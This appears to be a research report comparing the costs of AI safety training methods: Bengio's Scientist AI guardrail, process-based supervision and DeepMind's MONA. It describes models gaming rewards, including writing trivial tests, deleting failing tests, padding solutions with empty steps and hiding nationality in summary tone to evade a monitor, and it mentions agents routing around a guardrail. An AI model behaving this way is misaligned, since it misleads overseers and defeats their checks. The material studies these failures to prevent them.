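Bengio and colleagues describe what the relabelling must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. Engineers could decide which whole databases count as verified, so people wouldn't have to check every statement. A program would still have to turn trillions of words into attributed claims.

A rough calculation shows how much compute relabelling could add. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while reading or writing a token takes about two. Suppose a language model reads the whole training set and writes a relabelled version of the same length. If it is a tenth the size of the model being trained, it uses about 7% as much compute as the training run. If it has to be equally large, it uses 67%. A developer could reuse the relabelled data for later models, so even at the higher figure, most of this compute might be needed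 only once.

Training could also take more computation per document. For each claim in the data, the predictor has to evaluate the explainer's proposals as well as the record that someone made the claim. The argument that ordinary compute would be enough is about what a finished predictor could express, and it doesn't include this extra work.

Averaging over explanations increases the computation needed for each answer. Computing an exact posterior would require weighing every possible causal account of the world, which is intractable, so the system samples a few explanations instead. If it draws ten sets of five statements, the predictor has to evaluate all 50 statements and then answer the original question ten times. This takes 60 evaluations instead of one, plus the work of generating the statements. A guardrail check involves two questions, so it could need 120 evaluations.

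The multiplier would be smaller compared with current reasoning models, because they also generate long chains of text before they answer. The system can also answer without the explainer when a quick estimate is good enough. No one has tested how many samples a reliable answer takes, so the running cost could plausibly be anywhere from about the same as a reasoning model's to many times more.

A developer could avoid most of the training cost by fine-tuning an existing model on relabelled data with the new objective. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the result would probably be fine but that the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch. The paper accordingly specifies that the predictor must not start from a pretrained language model. Good results from a fine-tuned model would therefore only indirectly support the system that has the guarantee.

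Using less compute can also make the system less useful. The predictor then approximates the posterior less closely, and Bengio and colleagues would deal with the error by widening the safety margins and having the system withhold more answers.

### What a wrongly withheld step costs

A small error rate matters a great deal when a guardrail checks every step of a long task. If it wrongly withholds a share *q* of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the share of *n*-step tasks that it interrupts at least once is

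1 − (1 − q)^n

With *q* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Harmless steps wrongly withheld | 10-step tasks interrupted | 100-step tasks interrupted | 1,000-step tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If tasks become ten times longer, the guardrail's error rate has to fall tenfold to keep the number of interruptions per task the same. Agents are taking on longer tasks every year, so a guardrail that customers tolerate today could become unacceptable even if its error rate doesn't change.

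How much an interruption delays a task depends on how it is handled. At a 1% error rate, a 100-step task has one interruption on average. If a person can clear it in two minutes, an eight-minute job takes ten. If nobody is available, for example overnight, most jobs will be unfinished in the morning. The agent could also try another route, but then it might be learning how to get past the guardrail.

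False alarms also use up reviewers' attention. Suppose one step in 100,000 is harmful. A guardrail with a 1% error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. Reviewers with that workload might start approving everything.

In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated in certain kinds of work. If they all fell on the 1% of tasks that involve, say, security software, the other 99% would run without interruption. Customers who wanted the agent for that work couldn't use it at all, and they might include the ones who pay the most. A developer deciding whether to adopt the guardrail would therefore need to know its error rate for each kind of work as well as the average.

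### The planned tests

Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about ten billion parameters, from scratch using the Scientist AI objective and relabelled data. It would compare the honesty and capability of each model with those of an open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. This is close to the controlled experiment that gives the most direct estimate of an alignment tax.

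The second kind would fine-tune a larger existing model by increasing amounts and plot how deception and capability change. Bengio hopes deception will fall while capability holds steady. LawZero has already found that most of the open-weight models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a fall in scores would overstate how much capability is lost to the Scientist AI objective. One remedy would be to fine-tune a second copy for just as long on ordinary data and compare the two.

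LawZero's *Research*, the organisation's list of its work, includes no results from either comparison. The only experiment listed tests whether language models can detect artificial disturbances to their own internal activity. The other entries are a non-technical overview of the design and an earlier paper on the dangers of AI agents.

Even a good result from the first experiment would leave the Scientist AI's competitiveness at full scale uncertain. A Scientist AI that matched a rival model at ten billion parameters could still fall behind at a hundred times that size, as the LSTM fell behind the transformer. Running the comparison at several sizes would show whether a gap grows with size. Bengio presents the small models mainly as a way to persuade companies or governments to pay for a larger one.

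### Objections about capability and timing

One objection is that an AI can't learn how the world works without intervening in it, as scientists do when they run experiments. Bengio's answer is to separate choosing an experiment from wanting a particular result. A good predictor can estimate an experiment's information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty on average. For two rival theories, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

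H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the information gain is H before the experiment minus the average H after it. If the theories start out equally likely, H is 1 bit. Suppose a positive result has a probability of 90% under one theory and 10% under the other. Either result then leaves the theories at 90% and 10%, where H is 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the probabilities were 60% and 40% instead, the gain would be only 0.03 bits. The predictor can therefore identify the first experiment as the better one without preferring either outcome. People or ordinary code would carry it out, once the guardrail had checked it for harm.

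This works well for science, where an experiment can take weeks and choosing the right one saves much more time than the choice takes. It is less convincing for practical skills. Wiblin pointed out that earlier models had broad knowledge but struggled to navigate a web page until developers gave them extensive further training. Bengio would train the Scientist AI on records of what any agent did and what happened next, and would retrain it or add to its context as new records arrived. But somebody has to run those agents first. A rival AI that learns from its own mistakes might keep an advantage on tasks that no one has yet recorded, for the same reason that AlphaGo had to play against itself to surpass human players.

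Critics also expect agents to outcompete a system that never acts, as Branwen argued of tool AI in general. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor can stay non-agentic while the code around it searches, runs programs and takes other actions. A guardrail doesn't need to outperform agents, since companies would use it alongside them. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that banks and armed forces might pay for reliability even if the system were less capable.

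For the wider market, Bengio plans an agentic version. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and to meet a safety goal, then act on those estimates. An agent trained separately could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, so Bengio would train one network as both agent and guardrail. This would let developers stop the agent from favouring actions whose harm the guardrail can't judge reliably.

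The agentic version of Scientist AI is the most likely to win customers, but it has the least support so far. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics could give it the same guarantees, but the 2026 paper doesn't cover agents. The agentic version would also need about as much compute as a state-of-the-art model, and Bengio said it might take "more years than months".

One objection to the long timetable is that Scientist AI will arrive too late. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a two-year wait means competing with models trained on a hundred times as much. Bengio plans to have something useful at every stage, starting with an imperfect guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model. That might reduce the risk enough to allow time for the stronger versions. Wiblin worried that companies moving this fast might ignore even good results, and Bengio shared the concern.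 Bengio thinks these companies are shorter of attention than of money, which is one reason to start with an add-on that doesn't require them to change how they build their models.

Wiblin also objected that safety researchers might do more good by patching current models. If careful patching could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would reduce the risk four times as much as going from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that the two approaches aren't mutually exclusive and that developing Scientist AI would take only a fraction of what companies already spend. This is a good case for funding the research, but a company would still have to decide whether to pay for a full-scale model.

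### LawZero's budget

LawZero began with philanthropic money. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that it started with US$30 million and later received a major grant from the Gates Foundation. Be Giant reports a figure of $40 million, possibly in Canadian dollars, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that donors had given about US$35 million in all. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada.

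Wiblin contrasted LawZero with rivals that have US$100 billion. The government commitment is less than 0.3% of that. Before the announcement, Bengio had called hundreds of millions "peanuts" by comparison but enough for a proof of concept. The commitment wouldn't pay for the full-scale model, which Bengio estimates would take billions. That money would have to come from a company, a much larger philanthropic effort or, as Bengio would prefer, a coalition of governments.

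## Does rewarding good reasoning steps cost more than rewarding right answers?

Bengio's design avoids reinforcement learning on real-world results. A less drastic proposal keeps reinforcement learning but scores the individual steps that led to a result (process-based supervision) rather than only the result itself (outcome-based supervision). In 2023, scoring steps seemed to make models better at mathematics. By 2025, developers usually trained reasoning models without scoring steps.

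### One problem scored in two ways

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example from a model they trained on final answers. The model was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get six masks a day, but then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

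Twelve is the right answer, so an outcome-based grader gives the solution full marks, and training strengthens every step, including the nonsensical one about days. A process-based grader accepts the first step and rejects the second. The mistake is harmless here, but an AI could also reach a good-looking result through a step its developers would never have approved, such as deleting a test that its code fails.

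People can't easily grade every step while a model trains, so developers usually train a second network on a sample of human grades and use it to score the other steps. This network is called a step-level or process reward model. An outcome reward model is the equivalent for whole solutions.

### The safety case

Ought (2022), the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, made the best-known case for process-based training in "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". The post argues that any measure of results is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing its job. Ought would instead divide a long task into short ones that people understand and judge each one by whether it is done well. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would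 learn from the returns on past decisions, while a process-based one would learn to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools to help examine them.

Uesato and colleagues explain how this changes the incentive. If training rewards an assistant for its users' overall satisfaction, the assistant can gain by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people score each action separately, an action might still change users' tastes, but the change earns nothing later, so training doesn't strengthen it. (MONA, a later method, also withholds reward for later results.)

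In its strict form, the safety proposal is to never train on results, because a model rewarded for both steps and results can still gain by gaming the results. A developer can use step scores to improve results without adopting this proposal, for example by choosing the best of several solutions or adding the scores to a reward for the final answer. Most of the evidence on competitiveness is about this use, so it is weak evidence of how much a developer would lose by refusing to train on results.

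Ought expected that refusing to train on outcomes would hurt performance. It conceded that training a whole system on any one metric could almost always improve that metric, and that this approach had already won in computer vision and language processing. One commenter doubted that companies would keep a system process-based under that pressure. A reader also suggested that scarce human supervision might do more good if it went toward specifying outcomes better. But Ought thought process-based training should have the advantage in work like thirty-year policy forecasting, where nobody can train a model on the results because they don't exist yet.

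### The early experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their outcome-based method was reinforcement learning that kept only solutions with the right final answer. Their simplest process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

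| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
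| Human-written steps, then reinforcement learning on outcome model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written steps, then reinforcement learning on step-level model | Step-level reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Learning from steps didn't reduce accuracy, and it produced flawed reasoning much less often. The figures for flawed reasoning are noisy, however. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a solution, and 31.7% if only one did.

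The last two rows are almost the same, although one reward model was trained on final answers and the other on human judgements of steps. The outcome model seems to have learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. A developer who refused to reward results in those tasks would probably lose more measured performance but gain more safety.

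*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared step-level and outcome reward models on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The step-level model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the outcome model however many solutions there were to choose from, and its lead grew as the number rose. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-level model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

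Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller models with identical solutions, changing only the kind of supervision. The step-level model did better again, at every dataset size. Their explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so a reward model learns little from a label that marks the whole attempt wrong and much more from one that shows where the mistake is.

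They called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also worked better. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that step labels improved performance by about 8% over outcome labels, roughly the gain expected from eight times the training compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an eightfold increase equals about 11 months of growth.

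But this gain came from choosing between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. They also relied on final answers throughout, mostly sending labellers solutions with wrong answers and showing them the correct answer. Their negative tax therefore applies to step scores as a way of getting better results, and they left open whether it extends beyond mathematics.

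### What step labels cost

The published counts show how much more labelling the steps needed.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 530 | 12,000 |
| Solutions labelled | 1,560 | 75,000 |
| Step labels | 9,856 | 800,000 |
| Step labels per solution | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Step labels per problem | 19 | 67 |

Outcome-based training needs one correct answer per problem, so the last row is also the ratio of step labels to answers. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels before discarding some, and counting the discarded labels raises their ratio from 67 to about 90.

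Even that understates the difference, because a program can use the same answer to grade any number of solutions. They trained their outcome model on 100 solutions per problem, or about 1.2 million, using the same 12,000 answers. Labelling the steps in that many solutions would have taken nearly 13 million labels. If a label takes 30 seconds and labour costs $30 an hour, the 800,000 labels cost $200,000 and 13 million would cost over $3 million.

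The cost difference mostly disappears when there is no answer to check against. A person then has to read the solution to judge it, and as Lightman and colleagues point out, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. Their step labellers stopped there too. Step labels are therefore at their greatest disadvantage in mathematics and programming, and might cost little extra in policy analysis. Developers can also save money by labelling mainly convincing wrong solutions, which made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

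Researchers soon found ways to do without human labellers. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a reward model built entirely from automatic step labels. To score step *t*, a model finishes the solution *k* times from that point, and the score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer:

c_t = correct completions from step t / k

Scoring all *M* steps this way takes *k* × *M* completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this to about *k* × log₂ *M* by using binary search to find the first mistake. With eight completions per step and 32 steps, that is 40 completions instead of 256.

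Automatic labels remove most of the cost, but they also remove the safety benefit, because they apply outcome-based supervision to each step. A step scores well if it tends to lead to the right answer. In the face-mask problem, the model has already written 12 by the end of its second step. Almost every completion from there would give 12, so the step about "2 days in a day" would score close to 100%.

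Reward models trained on automatic labels are also worse at finding mistakes. The Qwen team at Alibaba compared three kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). A model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples found errors better than one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by an AI judge. The model trained on labels from repeated completions did worst, even though it had the most examples.

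### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Simple programs checked mathematical answers against a key and ran code against tests. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

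DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a given step was correct. AI labels weren't good enough, and human labelling wouldn't scale. A learned reward model also led to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in ways its designers didn't intend. Retraining the reward model to keep up took more compute and complicated the process. DeepSeek still thought step-level models were good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, it judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation. It gave no figures for this comparison and cautioned that its failure didn't prove the method couldn't work.

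R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question, which makes 5.3 million solutions. At 10.7 labels per solution, people would have needed to provide roughly 57 million labels to cover the reasoning steps. On the earlier assumptions about time and pay, this would have cost about $14 million and occupied 1,000 people working around the clock for 20 days. R1-Zero's solutions could run to thousands of tokens. If they had ten times as many steps as assumed here, labelling would have cost $140 million and taken 200 days. One of the largest companies might be able to afford this, but the delay would be a serious problem.

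A learned reward model avoids the delay, but reward hacking becomes the main worry. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that step-level models are easier to game than outcome models, because a model can pad its solution with wordy, empty steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. These problems weaken the safety case, which depended on the model having less to game, but they don't defeat it, because fooling a judge about the current step is a smaller problem than tampering with the world to improve a later score.

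After R1, training on checkable answers became the standard way to build reasoning models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the many attempts to reproduce R1 and lists step-level rewards as a direction for further research. Step-level rewards had also become much less useful than before for choosing between solutions. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that separate step-level reward models gave little or no benefit to R1 and QwQ-32B, another model trained by reinforcement learning, and could do worse than a majority vote. OpenAI may be an exception. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a common belief that OpenAI adds step rewards to outcome rewards, but this belief is inferred from the company's published research, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its method.

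### Whether final results contain enough information

In theory, learning from results alone looks much harder, because the learner has to work out which steps deserve the credit. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that it often isn't much harder. Suppose a developer has records of *n* attempts at a task with *H* steps and knows only the total score of each. The developer can look for a rule that gives every step a score, such that the scores in each attempt add up to its total, and then train on those step scores. When the rule is used to estimate how well a new strategy would do, the error is at most on the order of

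H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R| / δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate rules and δ is the accepted chance of failure. *C* measures coverage as the largest factor by which the new strategy takes any action in any situation more often than the recorded attempts did. As with step labels, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*.

The penalty for having only totals is therefore polynomial in the number of steps, but it can still be large. Under this formula, *n* must grow with *H*³ to keep the error constant, so a task with ten times as many steps could need up to 1,000 times as many attempts, though the real requirement may be much lower.

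The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the true step scores, that the true rule is among the candidates, and that coverage is good. Good coverage is hard to achieve with language models. Suppose a task has 20 choices between two options, the choices in the recorded attempts were random, and the new strategy always picks the first option. If each situation includes only which of the 20 choices is being made, *C* is 2. If it also includes all the earlier choices, *C* is 2^20, or about a million. A language model that treats each token as an action is in the second case, because its situation includes all the preceding text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage then loses its advantage.

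In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own data, as models do in reinforcement learning. Under similar conditions, they found an efficient method that needs only final results. But they also constructed two-step tasks in which learning from results takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step scores. If the scoring rule has *d* dimensions, doubling *d* roughly quadruples the attempts needed with step scores but squares the number needed with results alone.

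Final results can therefore be nearly as informative as step scores or vastly less so, depending on the task. Neither paper settles how much the strict safety proposal would reduce competitiveness, because both define a good strategy as one with a high total score, which means that cheating counts as a good step if it raises the total.

### Long tasks for agents

Step rewards have returned in research on agents, where a task may take hundreds of actions. DeepSeek's algorithm compares each attempt's reward *r* with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem:

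A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

When only final results are rewarded, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every attempt gets the same score. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. It would complete 61% of 50-step tasks but only 0.7% of 500-step tasks, so about 90% of groups of 16 attempts at a 500-step task would contain no success. Step scores could still distinguish an attempt that failed at step 400 from one that failed at step 3.

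*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a step reward that adds the final result to the average of several judgements of that step. It cites an earlier system, RLAnything, that consistently beat outcome-only training on computer interfaces, text games and programming. *AttnSR* (November 2026) uses the model's own attention to estimate which earlier steps mattered, then rewards or penalises those steps according to how the task ended. It reports better scores throughout training on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, with 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment.

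These methods all use step scores to get better results. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), almost all recent work in this area tries to get detailed feedback without human step labels. This often means estimating a step's value from the eventual result, which the strict proposal forbids. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) adds that repeated completions, the usual way to make these estimates, are unreliable for agents and become infeasible on long, complex tasks.

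Step scores can also fail to track success. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) reports an average step reward of 0.4894 on software tasks its agent solved and 0.4818 on those it didn't. An agent trained on scores like these could learn to take steps that score well without solving the task.

Judging the steps is still difficult, even with strong AI judges. *PRO-Step* (2026) compares two AI systems' labels for a model that searches for information and answers questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on reasoning steps. Reasoning steps were a small part of the sample, but they are what a process-based developer most needs to judge.

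Some researchers would replace the judges with programs. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes translating each step of a proof into Lean, a language that a computer can check. The check is hard to fool but can be too strict. It marked one sound step as wrong because the translation used a form of a theorem's name that the software didn't recognise. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking that each of an agent's steps meets a declared specification. Such checks need no labels, but they can only test what someone has specified. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes a less rigid check that scores the final answer and, separately, whether recorded evidence supports the intermediate work.

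### The cost of refusing to train on results

The experiment by Uesato and colleagues that comes closest to the strict proposal treated each step as a separate task. The model generated 96 candidates for each step and trained on the one that the step-level reward model scored highest. It got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% with the outcome reward model, a negligible difference. But the problems were easy, and the step-level model had started as a copy of the outcome model, so final answers had still influenced the training.

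Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Stop Summation* (2025), some models trained against a learned step-level reward model wrote out their thoughts without ever solving the problem. Others put the whole solution into one enormous step or produced meaningless text that scored well. The remedy was to add rewards for correct final answers, but one run with double the usual weight on step rewards still collapsed after 365 rounds of training.

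DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model as R1-Zero but used more conventional post-training. V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME, about half of R1-Zero's 77.9%. V3 wasn't trained under the strict proposal, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance a developer would lose by adopting it. But a developer who gave up training on results would need another way to make up most of that difference, and nobody has shown one at that scale.

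Rivals who train on results have much less of an advantage where no reliable checker exists, so refusing to train that way should hurt competitiveness less. DeepSeek couldn't simply apply its method to writing, because a model that trains for long against a learned judge of quality starts to exploit the judge. The company used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 rounds of R1's final training stage. However, many of the most valuable agent tasks are in software, where tests can check the result.

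Better labelling wouldn't remove every disadvantage, because people can only reward steps they recognise as good. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design. A system trained on results can try any layout and measure its area and power consumption, while a process-based system needs experts who can tell which design decisions are sound. The researchers suggest giving those experts AI assistance. Without it, a process-based developer would miss better layouts whose merits the experts couldn't see in advance.

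## What is lost by training an AI to care only about the current step?

An AI can learn schemes that take several steps even when every step is scored. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step also gets credit for later rewards, so training can reinforce an early step because it makes a later one easier to game. A myopic objective removes this credit, so the AI learns only from the score for its current step.

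An AI trained only on immediate rewards may never learn to do anything that takes preparation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a remedy called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which adds an overseer who judges how useful each step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can predict a step's consequences but must judge it before seeing them. The AI can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

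### What each kind of training rewards

At step *i* of a task with *T* steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) × r_T

Here *r* is the reward for each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops all the later rewards and favours the action that maximises

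r_i + F_i

where F_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI needs at least two steps to get an undeserved score. It does nothing about cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to check and can do less damage. A developer who relies on this argument has to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately and to rule out unacceptable harm.

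### An example with tests and code

Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its later reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes.

| First move | Overseer's approval | Later reward | Real quality of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Sound tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With ordinary training that counts only the later reward, the AI learns to choose the weak tests, which earn 1.0 compared with 0.7 for the sound ones, whereas with training on approval it learns to choose the sound tests, which score 0.8 compared with 0.2 for the weak ones.

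Ordinary training could also count both scores. If approval has weight *w*, the weak tests earn 0.2*w* + 1.0 and the sound ones 0.8*w* + 0.7, so the weak tests earn more whenever *w* is below 0.5. A developer could fix this by raising the weight, but only because this overseer can recognise weak tests. If the overseer approved both sets at 0.8, ordinary training would favour the weak tests at any weight. Myopic training would reward both sets equally, so it wouldn't push the AI towards cheating.

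A third option is for the AI to write an unfamiliar kind of test that leads to a program of quality 0.95 and earns a later reward of 0.95, but the overseer doesn't see the point of it and gives it 0.3. Under myopic training, the AI still learns to write the conventional sound tests, so the developer gets a program of quality 0.7, which is 0.25 lower than it could have been.

Ordinary training wouldn't find the better tests either as long as the weak ones earn 1.0. It would find them if the developer scored programs on reliable hidden tests, because the weak tests would then earn only 0.3. In this example, myopic training therefore gains 0.4 over ordinary training when the AI can game the later reward and loses 0.25 when it can't. The two break even at a 38% chance that the reward can be gamed. This calculation leaves out any serious harm a bad program could do, which would make myopic training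 worth choosing at a lower chance of gaming.

### DeepMind's three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an AI could increase its reward by cheating over several steps. In each comparison, they used the same scores for ordinary training and MONA, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The first resembles the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

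After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its training score was high, but it did badly on separate tests it hadn't written. For the same problem, the model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Its training score was lower, but it did much better on the separate tests.

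Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can avoid a particular kind of cheating, but it provides little evidence about whether MONA could improve a model that was already performing as well as it could.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

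0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score with almost no penalties from the monitor. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it stressed how little disposable income was left. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply.

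MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made no difference. It gave up about 0.6 of measured reward, all of which depended on information the developers didn't want the model to use. The monitor had less effect than one might expect. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality, which would make the experiment weaker evidence that monitoring teaches a model to hide things.

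The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a toy game on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera then sees the box and ends the game. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from data DeepMind had released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%. The calculation confirms what the data contain but isn't an independent repeat of the experiment.

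MONA did better than ordinary training by the developers' real standard in all three environments, but the researchers had chosen tasks with flawed rewards. They didn't measure how much performance MONA would lose on tasks where the reward is sound. In a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah said that more work was needed on this trade-off. A reader who asked for tests on tasks not chosen for their flawed rewards was told that the team had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. The core team had since moved on to other projects.

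### How far ahead the overseer can judge

How much performance MONA gives up depends mainly on how well the overseer foresees the consequences of actions. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds an optimal strategy if approval is ideal, meaning it equals the later reward that the best possible strategy would earn. If approval instead equals the later reward that a particular expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as that expert, because choosing the best current action and then following the expert can't be worse than following the expert throughout. Both results assume perfect training and measure success by the stated reward.

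A real overseer, unlike an ideal one, sometimes misjudges actions. Suppose it estimates each action's value, assuming the best possible continuation, to within ε. The action it prefers can then be at most 2ε worse than the best one, if it overrates the preferred action by ε and underrates the best by ε. Over *T* steps, the total loss is at most 2ε*T*. If a completed task is worth 1 and ε is 0.01, the loss over ten steps is at most 0.2. Over 100 steps, the limit is 2, which is more than the whole task is worth and so guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be much smaller, but small misjudgements can add up to more over longer tasks.

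In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the approval and found that the myopic agent did the intended task less reliably. They could make up for the flawed approval by letting the agent count rewards a few steps ahead. Even with large errors, there was some number of steps that gave good performance without cheating. In general, though, counting more steps also made cheating more likely, and a developer wouldn't know in advance how many steps the cheating would take.

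Conversational models have a similar problem when the reward for each turn doesn't account for later ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes models trained on next-turn rewards as doing well on the immediate turn at the expense of the whole conversation. But a model rewarded for whole conversations still learned to raise its reward model's scores by asking several questions at once, while its results on a separate benchmark first improved and then declined. MONA wouldn't have prevented this either, because the trick works within a single turn.

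A developer could spend more to improve the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues suggest asking the AI to explain its action, commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. But delegating the judgement carries a risk. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it.

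The cheapest way to estimate a step's later value would be to finish the task automatically from that step and label the step by the result, but MONA can't use such labels safely. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decisions and based approval on the results, the trained model learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require approval to depend on how good a step looks, not on its results.

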